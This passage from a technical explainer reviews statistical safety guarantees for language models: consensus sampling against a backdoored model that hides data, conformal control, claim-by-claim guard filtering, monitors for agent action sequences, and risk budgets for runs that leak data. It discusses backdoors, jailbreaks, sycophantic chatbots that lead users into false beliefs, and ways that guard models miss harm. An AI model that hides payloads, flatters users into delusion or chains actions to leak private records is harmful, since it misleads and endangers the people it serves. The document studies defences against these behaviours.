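The bound is often too pessimistic for large R. The software stops once it accepts a reply, so extra rounds matter only if all the earlier ones failed. Kalai and colleagues' formulas imply that the risk never exceeds the average risk divided by Z, however many rounds the operator allows. For Z = 0.1 that is one in 100,000, even with 500 rounds. But Z differs between requests, and computing it exactly requires adding up probabilities over all possible replies. An operator who wants a guarantee without knowing Z has to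 use the bound based on R.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for a given set of models and a given s, no other rule can reduce both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk. A better acceptance test therefore won't remove this trade-off. The operator needs models that overlap more, or a better fallback. If accepted answers score 0.85 for helpfulness and refusals score 0.1, average helpfulness is 0.76 with 12% abstention and only 0.24 with 82%. If the system hands questions to a pharmacist instead of refusing, and a handover scores 0.73, the average is about 0.75 even with 82% abstention, but pharmacists then answer about four in five questions.

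### Why long answers rarely overlap

Two safe models can differ on harmless details, and in a long text these differences add up. Suppose model A writes "do not" 60% of the time and "don't" otherwise, while model B does the opposite. Their overlap is 80% for one such choice, about 4% for 100 independent choices, and below 0.01% for 400. If a third model has no overlap with either, Z is half the overlap between A and B, so with R = 20, consensus sampling abstains about 64% of the time on an answer with 100 of these choices.

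Real models may do somewhat better because the choices aren't independent. A text that begins with "don't" tends to continue that way. But Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation and cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

In their own test, they gave an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

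This confirms that the method works as designed, but it provides little evidence about overlap, because both ordinary sources were the same model and agreed perfectly. Two models from different companies would agree far less. Here Z is almost exactly one half, so theory predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fits the results given that there were only 30 prompts.

Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. For example, large models could write short hints for a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, and the small model would write the answer. They also point out that overlap is much higher when the possible answers are limited, as in a yes-or-no decision.

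Consensus sampling is therefore a natural addition to a menu of approved answers. Three models would word an answer about wine differently, but they may well pick the same item from a list of 200. If they give that item probabilities of 80%, 75% and 70%, then Z is at least 0.725, and with R = 2 the system abstains less than 8% of the time. A single faulty model would then be unlikely to make the system select the wrong item.

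### Safe compared with what?

These numbers depend on reference models that are almost never harmful. Adam Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, guessed that users could get harmful output from the models of the time in perhaps 5% of attempts. Ten times that is 50%, and with R = 20 the bound reaches 100%. Kalai therefore recommends the method for harms that a properly working model would almost never cause, such as planting a security hole, a category that doesn't yet include bad medical advice.

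Setting s too high also undermines the guarantee. If the operator assumes three models are safe but only two are, and the next safest causes harm 30% of the time, the average risk of the three is about 10%, which is too high for the bound to be useful.

Even for a good model, it is hard to establish that the risk of a harmful reply is below one in a million. With ordinary sampling, a developer would need about three million harmless replies to a single prompt to be 95% confident of this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls naive sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the work by sampling from a model steered toward harmful output and then correcting for how much likelier the steering made each reply. The estimate still depends on another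 model's judgement of which replies are harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also steers generation toward harm, but it does so to prove a lower bound on the risk, and consensus sampling needs an upper bound.

The models may also share a fault. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models at once, so consensus sampling protects better against a backdoor in one model than against these jailbreaks. Models can also share ordinary mistakes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies medical questions on which all the language models in a group gave the same answer. When the researchers showed the models retrieved counter-evidence, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The check helps, but most of the wrong answers survived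 it. The paper's method, which abstains when agreement looks unreliable, answered 55% of the unanimous questions and was still wrong on 9% of those, which is 90,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in the example.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant released in December 2025 that never abstains. It works like the original for R rounds. If every round fails, the software keeps up to s of the rejected replies, choosing those that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each of these, it ignores the s lowest probabilities and adds up the others. It then sends the reply with the largest sum.

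This adds a term to the bound:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that a reply chosen in this way is harmful. With R = 20 and Z = 0.01, the system has to choose a rejected reply for 82% of requests. If just 1% of those replies are harmful, they add a risk of 0.8%, about 400 times the original bound. Cui and colleagues argue that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true for any fixed Z above zero, but with Z = 0.01 it takes about 1,150 rounds to bring the share of forced answers below one in 100,000, and each round means writing a new reply and scoring it with every model.

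The last step also favors confident models. With three models and s = 2, the sum is the highest probability that any model gives the reply. A tampered model can give its own harmful reply a probability near 100%, so if that reply is among the final candidates, the step will usually select it.

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations based on the output probabilities of three small Qwen models, with artificially distorted probabilities for the unsafe ones. On average, the original abstained 76% of the time. The "safe rate", defined as the share of final responses that came from a safe model, was 12.6% for the original and 77.4% for the variant. Abstentions lower this rate. The variant sent a reply from an unsafe model for about 23% of requests, almost twice the original's 12% or so, although a larger share of the variant's answers came from safe models.

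The source of a reply is also a poor measure of harm. An unsafe model can write a good answer, and the original method is supposed to let it through if the safe models might have written it too. The simulations didn't include a check for whether replies were harmful, so we can't use them to estimate ρ.

Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the software flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or return a rejected reply. With R = 20 and Z = 0.01, it would abstain on 41% of requests and return a rejected reply on another 41%, which halves the added risk. The coin flip doesn't take into account what the customer asked. A pharmacy could instead allow rejected replies to questions about opening hours and send every failed question about a medicine to a pharmacist.

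## Conformal policy control: measuring how far a model may depart from a safe one

VALID and consensus sampling both limit a reply's probability relative to reference models, but neither uses records of which replies turned out to be harmful. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to set a similar limit. The developer states how much average harm is tolerable, and the method calculates how far a new model may depart from one that is already safe.

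This method relies on the probabilities that the two models give to each reply, which the developer can compute. Unlike SafeOpt, it doesn't require knowing how steeply harm changes between similar texts.

### Capping the new model's probabilities

The safe policy, π0, might be the pharmacy's current assistant. Its average harm must be at most the tolerated level, α. The new policy, πt, is a version trained to be more helpful but not yet tried on customers. The developer also needs a sample of the safe policy's past replies, each with a harm score from 0 to some maximum B. The simplest score is 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful.

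The method combines the two policies into a controlled one, which gives reply y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

min(πt(y|x), β × π0(y|x)).

The method caps each response's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant can give three replies to the question about wine and stroke medication. "Yes, that is fine" is harmful and worth 0, "Ask your pharmacist" is worth 0.4, and correct advice about the customer's own medicine is worth 1.

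| β | "Ask your pharmacist" | Advice on that medicine | "Yes, that is fine" | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (same as the safe policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 0.76 |
| 10 (same as the new policy) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.68 |

The new policy gives useful advice more often than the safe policy, but it also gives the dangerous answer ten times as often. The cap applies the same limit to both replies. With β = 1, both become 2.5 times as likely as under the safe policy. A filter that detected the dangerous answer could remove it and keep all the good advice. Still, a moderate cap makes the assistant more helpful than the new policy alone, because it reduces the probability of the dangerous answer most.

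The software can produce these probabilities without computing them for every possible text. It drafts a reply with the new policy and keeps it with probability β × π0/πt, or always if that is more than 1. With β = 1, it keeps 40% of drafts, so it needs 2.5 on average. Long texts can require far more drafts, averaging 25 with β = 1 if two models overlap by only 4%, as in the earlier example with 100 small choices of wording. Prinster and colleagues also describe drafting with the safe policy, which is faster when β is small.

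A fixed menu can serve as the safe policy, but then the assistant can never say anything outside the menu, because such text has a probability of 0 under π0, and β times 0 is still 0. The method could still help a new model choose better among the 200 approved answers, provided the old software sometimes varied its answer to the same question. Otherwise, every alternative answer would also have a probability of 0.

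### Estimating harm from the old policy's record

The developer can estimate the controlled policy's harm without showing customers any new replies. To do this, the developer weights each past reply's outcome by the reply's probability under the controlled policy divided by its probability under the safe one. If the controlled policy would give a reply twice as often as the safe policy, that reply's outcome counts twice.

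Suppose 1,000 customers asked about wine, and the safe policy told 800 to ask a pharmacist, gave 180 advice on their medicine and told 20 that wine was fine. With β = 1, each of the 20 harmful replies has a weight of 2.5, for a total of 50. All the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated harm is 50/1,000, or 5%.

The obvious next step would be to estimate the harm for many values of β and choose the boldest one that looks safe. But some estimates will be too low by chance, and this rule tends to pick them. Prinster and colleagues instead extend conformal risk control, an existing technique for choosing a setting from labelled cases. It adds an imaginary case with the worst possible outcome, to stand in for the next customer, and requires the average to stay within the limit even so:

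(Σ w(i) × harm(i) + w_max × B) / (Σ w(i) + w_max) ≤ α.

Here w(i) is the weight of past reply i, and w_max is the largest weight that the next reply could have.

The search starts with the smallest β, which reproduces the safe policy, and moves up until a value fails. With a tolerance of 6%, β = 1 passes because (50 + 2.5)/1,002.5 is 5.2%. β = 2 fails at 7.0%, so the search stops and the assistant uses β = 1. The search would never reach β = 5, even if that value happened to look safe in this sample.

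Ordinary conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. That needn't be true here, since a new policy can be safer than the old one in some respects and worse in others. Prinster and colleagues avoid this assumption by starting from the cautious end. The method can also run for several rounds, adding each controlled policy's replies to the record.

### The stability term

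Prinster and colleagues prove that the controlled policy's average harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The stability parameter ε is an upper limit on the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data is swapped for another. If β typically changes by 1%, ε is about 0.01, and with α = 6% and B = 1 the bound rises only from 6% to 6.9%.

The same instability is a serious problem when harm is rare. If α is 0.01% and ε is still 0.01, the bound is about 1%, a hundred times the stated tolerance. To keep the bound below twice the tolerance, ε has to be about 0.0001 or less. This may be hard to achieve because the choice of β can depend on whether the sample happens to contain one harmful reply or two.

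The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are impractical to compute after several rounds because they involve every order in which the data could have arrived. The software treats all past policies as a single mixture and replaces the largest possible weight with the largest one in a sample. If the sample misses a rare reply with a much larger weight, the software underestimates the maximum. The proof therefore supports the design but doesn't fully cover the software that Prinster and colleagues tested.

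### Ten thousand harmless cases

The imaginary bad case sets a minimum amount of data. Suppose all n past replies were harmless, all weights are equal and harm scores are 0 or 1. The estimate is then 1/(n + 1), so the method needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Meeting a tolerance α of 1% requires 99 cases if none are harmful, and a tolerance of 0.01% requires 9,999. Each harmful case adds 1/α to the requirement, so a sample with one harmful case would need about 20,000 cases in total to meet the 0.01% tolerance.

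If the weights are all equal, the controlled policy is still the safe one. As the controlled policy departs further from the safe one, some replies get larger weights, and so does the imaginary bad case. If the weights of the past replies average about 1, the minimum becomes w_max × (1/α − 1).

| Tolerated harm, α | Largest weight 1 | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 45 | 450 |
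| 1% | 99 | 495 | 4,950 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,995 | 49,950 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 49,995 | 499,950 |

Weights, like VALID's ratio, grow quickly with the length of a reply. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 13,800 times as likely. Even with a tolerance of 1%, allowing that weight would require 1.4 million harmless cases. With less data, the search stops at a lower β and the assistant keeps writing much as it did before.

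These are the smallest requirements because the guarantee is only an average over the samples the developer could have drawn. Under a simpler rule, a pharmacy might use a model if 9,999 test replies are all harmless and otherwise use a harmless fallback. A model that harms three customers in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing. Averaged over all possible samples, the rule leads to harm for only 0.15 customers in 10,000, but a pharmacy whose model passes by luck exposes its customers to the full risk of three in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the pharmacy would need the 30,000 harmless cases calculated earlier for prescriptions.

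Chittepu and colleagues aim for that kind of confidence, but their usual test works poorly when harm is rare. It adds a margin based on how much the harm scores vary. If every score in the sample is 0, the margin is also 0, and ten harmless replies would seem to prove there is no risk. Their learned scores vary continuously, which avoids this case. They also offer a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any bounded score but would need about 150 million harmless cases to show that the risk is at most 0.01%.

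Their method can only pass or reject a finished model. Conformal policy control can discard enough of a failing model's riskier drafts to make the model usable.

### Medical claims, training data and synthetic sequences

In their medical experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested their version of conformal risk control as a filter for claims, without a safe policy or a cap on probabilities. The data came from about 4,850 medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, had answered. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The filter removed every claim whose confidence score was below a threshold, to limit the share of false claims among those that remained.

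A stricter threshold doesn't always reduce the share of false claims. If an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true ones at 0.8 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.85 leaves only the false claim. The filter therefore searched from the strictest threshold downward. It kept the average share of false claims at or below each of 20 targets, from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, often far more.

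This is good evidence that the calibration works, but weaker evidence that the filtered answers are safe. The usefulness score counts all true claims equally, so deleting "Don't take this with blood thinners" lowers the score no more than deleting a remark about the colour of the tablets.

The second experiment did use policy control, to choose training data for models that predict numbers, such as the noise of an aircraft wing. The learner began with 48 records and picked ten more, preferring those it was least certain about. Prinster and colleagues artificially marked unusual records as likely to be unsuitable. The method kept the rate of unsuitable choices at the 20% target while the predictions improved, and in some cases the predictions were better than without the limit.

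In the third experiment, a language model with only 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of designing proteins. The rules made some sequences invalid, and a program scored the rest. Without control, more than 80% of the model's sequences were soon invalid. Control kept the invalid share near the limit the researchers set, and moderate limits slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

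But those moderate limits were above 60%. An invalid sequence wastes only one test, so a 60% failure rate can be worth accepting, but no pharmacy could accept that rate for harmful advice. A limit that high is also far easier to certify than a low one, because with equal weights a single good case is enough. None of the three experiments involved open conversation, where replies are long, prompts vary widely and harm should be rare.

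### An average over customers

The guarantee limits harm on average across customers, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that it is less informative about a particular action in a particular context. If 2% of the pharmacy's customers take blood thinners, half of them could get harmful advice and the overall rate would still be 1%. Calibrating separately for this group would take about 5,000 customers for a limit of 1% and about 500,000 for 0.01%, because only one customer in 50 belongs to it.

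The average also depends on who asks. The weights correct for changes in the model, but not for changes in its users. Suppose the assistant harms 0.8% of people who ask about blood thinners and nobody else. If people asking about blood thinners make up 1% of customers, the average is 0.008%, within a limit of 0.01%. If a nearby clinic closes and their share rises to 5%, the average becomes 0.04%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

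Prinster and colleagues suggest recalibrating after such a shift or accepting some loss of control, and they point to statistical tests that can detect the shift. A pharmacy could start by monitoring the questions people ask, since it sees those long before it learns who was harmed. A better assistant may itself cause a shift if people begin to trust it with harder questions.

Deliberate attacks are worse, because they needn't resemble anything in the past data. Suppose a jailbreak makes the new policy almost certain to give a harmful reply, with a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, and the safe policy has these probabilities reversed. With β = 1, the cap lowers the harmful reply's probability to one in a million, the same as the refusal's. After rescaling, the controlled policy gives each reply half the time.

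Consensus sampling would nearly always abstain here. A developer could get much the same protection by sending the safe policy's reply after a few drafts are rejected. The assistant would then be more conservative on prompts where the two models disagree strongly, which are probably the prompts that call for more caution.

### Errors in the harm labels

All these calculations treat the harm labels as correct. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether reference answers supported their claims, so it could easily have repeated its own mistakes. Some of the reference answers also came from language models.

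False alarms make it impossible to meet a harm limit below the false-alarm rate. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten false alarms. The estimated harm rate is then at least 0.11%, so the assistant immediately fails a limit of 0.01% and stays with the safe policy. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion.

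Missed harm is more dangerous. Suppose one reply in 10,000 from the safe policy contains a subtle error that the reviewers miss. If the new policy learned from the same reviewers' scores, it may have learned to favour such replies. A weight of 20 would raise their frequency to 0.2%, while the estimated harm from them stayed at zero. It would take little work to have different reviewers check the replies with the largest weights, since those are the ones the new policy would send more often.

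### C-SafeGen: checking each claim as the model writes it

Conformal policy control assesses whole replies, whereas *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks each reply as the language model writes it. Each time the language model finishes a claim, usually at a full stop or a new line, a guard model (a classifier trained to detect harmful text) assesses the reply so far. If the risk looks too high, the software deletes the latest claim and the language model writes another. If the language model gets stuck, the software makes random changes to the model's internal state to get a different claim.

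A separate calculation gives an upper limit on the average risk score, based on a set of test prompts. It can also find settings that, with high probability, keep the average below a chosen target. The researchers tested this on two Llama models, using prompts designed to elicit harmful replies and adding text optimised to break the models' safety training. With a target of 0.10, the measured risk stayed below the target in every setting they tried.

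Checking claim by claim was also fast, taking about 7 seconds per prompt, or less than 5 when the software stored its earlier calculations. Writing ten complete replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

The guard model also supplies the risk scores, which is a weakness. If it scores a harmful claim as safe, the software keeps the claim and the certificate counts it as harmless. The certificate therefore limits only the harm that the guard model detects, and a pharmacist would have to check how often those detections match real harm. The experiments measured risk and speed but not how useful the replies remained.

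Deleting only the latest claim can also leave the model with a risky opening. Suppose two openings are equally likely, and the guard model rejects 90% of the continuations after one of them and none after the other. If the software restarted the whole reply after each rejection, the risky opening would appear in 9% of finished replies. If it rewrites only the last claim, the risky opening remains in 50%. Kang and colleagues state that their basic algorithm gives the same results as filtering whole replies, but this example shows that this isn't always true. The difference matters if the guard model misses some harmful claims, because the language model then gets more chances to write one that the guard misses.

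### Limiting needless interventions

A filter can also do damage by changing replies that were fine. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, limit how often this happens. They train a small classifier to estimate, from the language model's internal state, the chance that the finished reply will be safe. Before adding a token, the software checks this estimate and draws another token if the estimate is below a threshold c.

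Simple counting shows why needless interventions are limited when the estimates are exact. Suppose the model would write 1,000 replies without the filter, 950 of them safe and 50 unsafe. With c = 0.5, at least half of the replies that ever fall below the threshold must turn out to be unsafe. Since only 50 are unsafe, at most 50 safe replies can fall below it, or 5.3% of the 950. With c = 0.8, only a fifth of the flagged replies need be unsafe, so the filter could disturb up to 200 safe ones, or 21%. For prompts with the same chance p of a safe reply, the general formula is

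share of safe replies disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

Estimates contain errors, so the researchers use conformal risk control to set the threshold from a separate sample of safe replies. In their tests, the rate of needless interventions closely followed the chosen limit.

| Dataset | Limit on needless interventions | Harmless replies, no filter | Harmless replies, controlled decoding | Harmless replies, value filter |
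|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |

Controlled decoding is an older method that makes safer tokens more likely without banning the others. The value filter also performed well when the researchers added random errors to the safety estimates, beating controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

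However, the filter achieved these gains when it was allowed to change 45% to 85% of the replies that were already safe. Changing a token isn't the same as refusing, and the new reply may be just as useful, but a limit of 85% offers little protection. Across the full range of settings, Einbinder and colleagues found that their method stayed closer to the original replies than competing methods did and was about as helpful or better at the same level of safety. A small Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and also judged the results, so its errors could have affected the comparison.

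This guarantee complements conformal policy control, which limits harm but not the number of good replies it discards. A pharmacy would want both limits, but they may conflict. If the pharmacy lets the filter change only 5% of safe replies, the filter may have to let some harmful replies through.

### Proving that some risk remains

Even a large sample of harmless replies doesn't show exactly how small the risk of a harmful one is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a lower bound on that risk by searching for harmful replies and adding up their exact probabilities. The search explores the tree of possible continuations, starting with those that are fairly likely and whose internal representations resemble those of known harmful replies. Unexplored continuations can only add to the total, so the risk is certain to be at least as large as the sum.

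In one test, a small Llama model received a request for dangerous information. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 tokens produced roughly 70 replies, none of them harmful. From this sample alone, the risk of a harmful reply could be anything from zero to 4.9%. A search using the same number of tokens gave a proven minimum of 6 in 10 million. For a different model and prompt, the proven minimum was only about 3 in 100 trillion, while the ordinary sample was consistent with a risk of up to 28%.

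Such a result can show that a model fails a strict standard, but not that it passes. A model with a proven minimum of 6 in 10 million fails a limit of one in 10 million, but may or may not meet a limit of 0.01%. Each calculation also covers only one prompt, so a pharmacy would have to repeat it for every wording its customers might use.

In the main experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. The lower limit is exact for that definition, but the definition includes warnings that mention a listed word and misses dangerous advice that uses none of them. A pharmacy could use the search to find bad replies that ordinary testing misses, and have a pharmacist read them before deciding whether the model is fit to answer customers.

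## Conversations and action sequences: when acceptable steps add up to harm

A pharmacist who reads replies one at a time could approve every reply in a conversation that ends badly. Most of the methods so far can miss the same kind of harm because they treat each choice as a separate bandit round.

In a bandit problem, a choice has no effect on later situations. A slot machine's odds stay the same whichever machine the gambler tried before. Similarly, in InstructGPT's training, the model's response to one prompt did not affect which prompt came next.

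In a sequential decision problem, an action can affect which situation comes next. The problem has a state s, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and a probability p(s′|s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In a bandit, that probability is the same for every action.

Much of the state in a chatbot conversation is what the user believes and intends. If the pharmacy assistant says that one glass of wine is usually fine, the customer may next ask about three glasses, or may stop asking the pharmacist. The software can only estimate such changes from what the customer types.

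### True statements that lead to a false belief

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user says either that they are safe or that they aren't, more often choosing the view they find likelier. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one of them. The user applies the rules of probability correctly, but assumes that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

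Suppose the chatbot always reports whichever fact better supports what the user just said. It never says anything false. But when the user voices the false belief, the chatbot finds a fact to support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time. If b is the user's confidence in the false belief, the chance that the next fact supports it is

0.64 × b + 0.16 × (1 − b).

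This exceeds one half once b is above 0.71. Three misleading facts in a row raise an undecided user's b to 0.77, and from there the chatbot's true statements push the user further from the truth on average.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even a chatbot that stated only true facts, and favored the user's opinion in only 10% of rounds, misled significantly more users than an impartial one. Warning users about the bias helped but didn't eliminate the problem. The simulated users don't reason like real people, but a pharmacist could have approved every fact the chatbot stated, so restricting a chatbot to true statements doesn't prevent this kind of harm.

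Logs of real conversations are harder to interpret. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to last much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have written them and stayed longer anyway. Chatbots also claimed to be sentient more often in long conversations, which may mean that safeguards weaken over many turns. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, so the logs can't show how common such harm is.

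### When the baseline stops helping

Conservative UCB can always rebuild its budget by playing the baseline. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) explains why this may fail in a sequential problem. The paper compares the learner's total reward with what the baseline would have earned from the beginning. When the learner returns to the baseline, it may be in a state the baseline would never have reached, where even the baseline does badly.

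In the earlier example, the floor rose by 0.45 per round, so a failed trial reduced the budget by 0.45, which took nine baseline rounds to recover. Now suppose that a bad answer also makes the customer distrust the assistant, so the approved answers are worth only 0.3 for the next ten rounds. Each of those rounds reduces the budget by another 0.15, even though the assistant has gone back to its approved answers. The total reduction is 1.95, which takes 39 normal baseline rounds to recover.

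The simulated user also recovers slowly. An impartial chatbot reports on average 0.2 more true-leaning than false-leaning facts per round. A user who is 99% sure of the falsehood needs a surplus of about 12 true-leaning facts to become undecided again, which takes around 60 rounds.

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. It uses past data to find a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities. It then assumes the worst values in that range, subtracts an allowance for starting each policy in a bad state, and tries a new policy only if the total would still be above the floor.

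In a test on a stock-ordering problem with room for six items, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 eventually behaved like the unconstrained algorithm. It always satisfied the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it early on. But stock levels are visible and take only seven values, whereas a customer's beliefs are neither visible nor easy to count.

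For action sequences, the bound on the number of baseline steps grows with √T, whereas for bandits it stays roughly constant. The proof also assumes that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. This may hold when a customer loses trust in the assistant, but it fails for a fatal overdose, so the proof does not cover the harms that matter most to a pharmacy.

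The problem is much simpler if every conversation has the same length and starts afresh. Each conversation can then be treated as one bandit round, and the number of baseline conversations grows only logarithmically with the total number of conversations. A developer can clear the assistant's memory between conversations, but this doesn't give a completely fresh start because the customer still remembers earlier advice.

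### Keeping every episode safe

The floor in CUCRL2 still allows good periods to offset bad ones. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a limit to each episode, such as one conversation or one drone flight. The drone may briefly use a lot of power, as long as it doesn't drain its battery. With probability at least 1 − δ, the paper's algorithm never uses a policy that breaks the limit.

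When the algorithm can't find a new policy that passes a pessimistic safety check, it uses one already known to be safe. Otherwise, it searches for a policy that gives safety just enough weight to pass, so that it can explore as freely as possible.

The guarantee requires every episode to have the same length and starting state. The transition probabilities must be linear in d known features, and the developer needs a policy that beats the safety threshold by some margin ξ. The guarantee allows only one limit, so a pharmacy couldn't set separate limits for overdoses and privacy leaks. The limit applies to the expected total for an episode, so individual conversations can still exceed it even when the policy satisfies it.

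For episodes of H steps, the bound on how often the algorithm falls back on the safe policy is proportional to d³H⁴/ξ², ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 10 features (d), 50 replies per conversation (H) and a margin (ξ) of 5 out of a possible 50, d³H⁴/ξ² comes to 250 million conversations. The real number may be far lower, but the bound doesn't help in planning a pilot.

An assistant also has to know when it can still prevent harm. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, call a state safe only if some sequence of actions from there avoids failure. They score each state by

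V = the maximum, over policies, of the smallest distance to failure at any later time.

If V is negative, failure is inevitable. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to steer around an obstacle and has only 25 left. The only options on its menu are left, right and straight ahead. Each avoids a crash in the next step but leads to one later.

In a simulated driving test, Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The monitor prevented crashes by stopping the simulation, but the car reached its goal no more often than it did without the monitor. Adding a policy for steering away from danger hardly helped because the monitor usually triggered it too late. A system trained on what happened later in each drive did much better. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs when it steered the whole way, compared with 85.2% for a version that was given the car's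 exact position.

Another test involved a shopping cart with a $50 limit, from which the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. One model removed cheaper items and left more expensive ones in the cart. Every removal brought the total closer to the limit, but the cart was still over budget at checkout. Training a monitor to predict such failures requires a simulator that reliably signals harm, and a simulated customer is probably much less reliable than a simulated car.

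*PASTABench* (2026) tests monitors on sequences labeled with the first turn that shows a visible warning sign and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A review at the end of the sequence would be too late to prevent that harm.

### Fifty small risks

Even without these complications, small risks add up. Suppose each reply has at most a 10⁻⁴ chance of causing harm. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is at most

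50 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.5%,

or up to 5,000 conversations in a million. This limit doesn't require the risks to be independent. If they are, the number is about 4,988, and if harmful replies cluster in the same conversations, it is lower.

The limit holds only if late replies are as safe as early ones. If the risk is 10⁻⁴ for each of the first ten replies but 10⁻³ for each of the next 40, the total can reach 4.1%, or 41,000 conversations in a million. A developer who tested only the first ten replies would miss nearly all of this risk.

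To keep the risk for a whole 50-reply conversation at 0.01%, the pharmacy could limit each reply's risk to two in a million. The conformal method would then need at least 499,999 harmless replies. The pharmacy could instead calibrate on whole conversations, which would take at least 9,999 harmless ones and almost the same amount of reading. But a reviewer who reads whole conversations can also notice harm that no single reply causes.

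### Two harmless actions, one leak

Adding up the risks of single steps misses harm that arises only when the steps are combined. Suppose a pharmacy's agent is allowed to read patients' records and send messages outside the pharmacy. Reading a record does no harm if its contents stay inside, and neither does sending a message that contains nothing private. Tested separately, both actions have a harm rate of zero, so their risks add up to zero, even though the agent can leak a patient's record by reading it and then sending its contents in a message.

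People can also misuse permitted answers by combining them. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out that actions that are plausible individually can produce an unsafe outcome together. Reviewers can't check every sequence in advance, because a menu of 200 answers allows about 10¹¹⁵ sequences of 50.

Automatic filters may also miss the connection. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) gave guard models pairs of cases that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The guard models did no better than chance at telling which case was unsafe, even though a simple classifier could read the difference from their internal states.

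The pharmacy could make its menu depend on what has already happened. For example, once the agent has read a patient's record, the software could remove outside messages from the menu for the rest of the session. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) favors such explicit limits over relying on the model to infer what is safe. An action-selector also makes leaks less likely, because its model never sees what an action returns. But either restriction would stop the agent from summarizing a patient's test results and emailing them to the patient.

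### G-CARB: one risk budget for a whole run

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop harmful combinations of actions while allowing useful ones. Before each action, a program scores that action's risk, taking earlier actions into account. If the score is above a threshold, the agent stops and hands over to a person or an isolated test environment.

The program represents the agent's run as a graph, with one node for each past action and one for the proposed action. It links an earlier action to a later one if both involve the same object, such as a file or an account, or if the later action uses the earlier one's output or repeats distinctive text from it. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the program looks for paths from a private source to that action and gives the scorer only the records on those paths. If it finds no such path, it gives the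 scorer the proposed action and the earlier actions that led to it.

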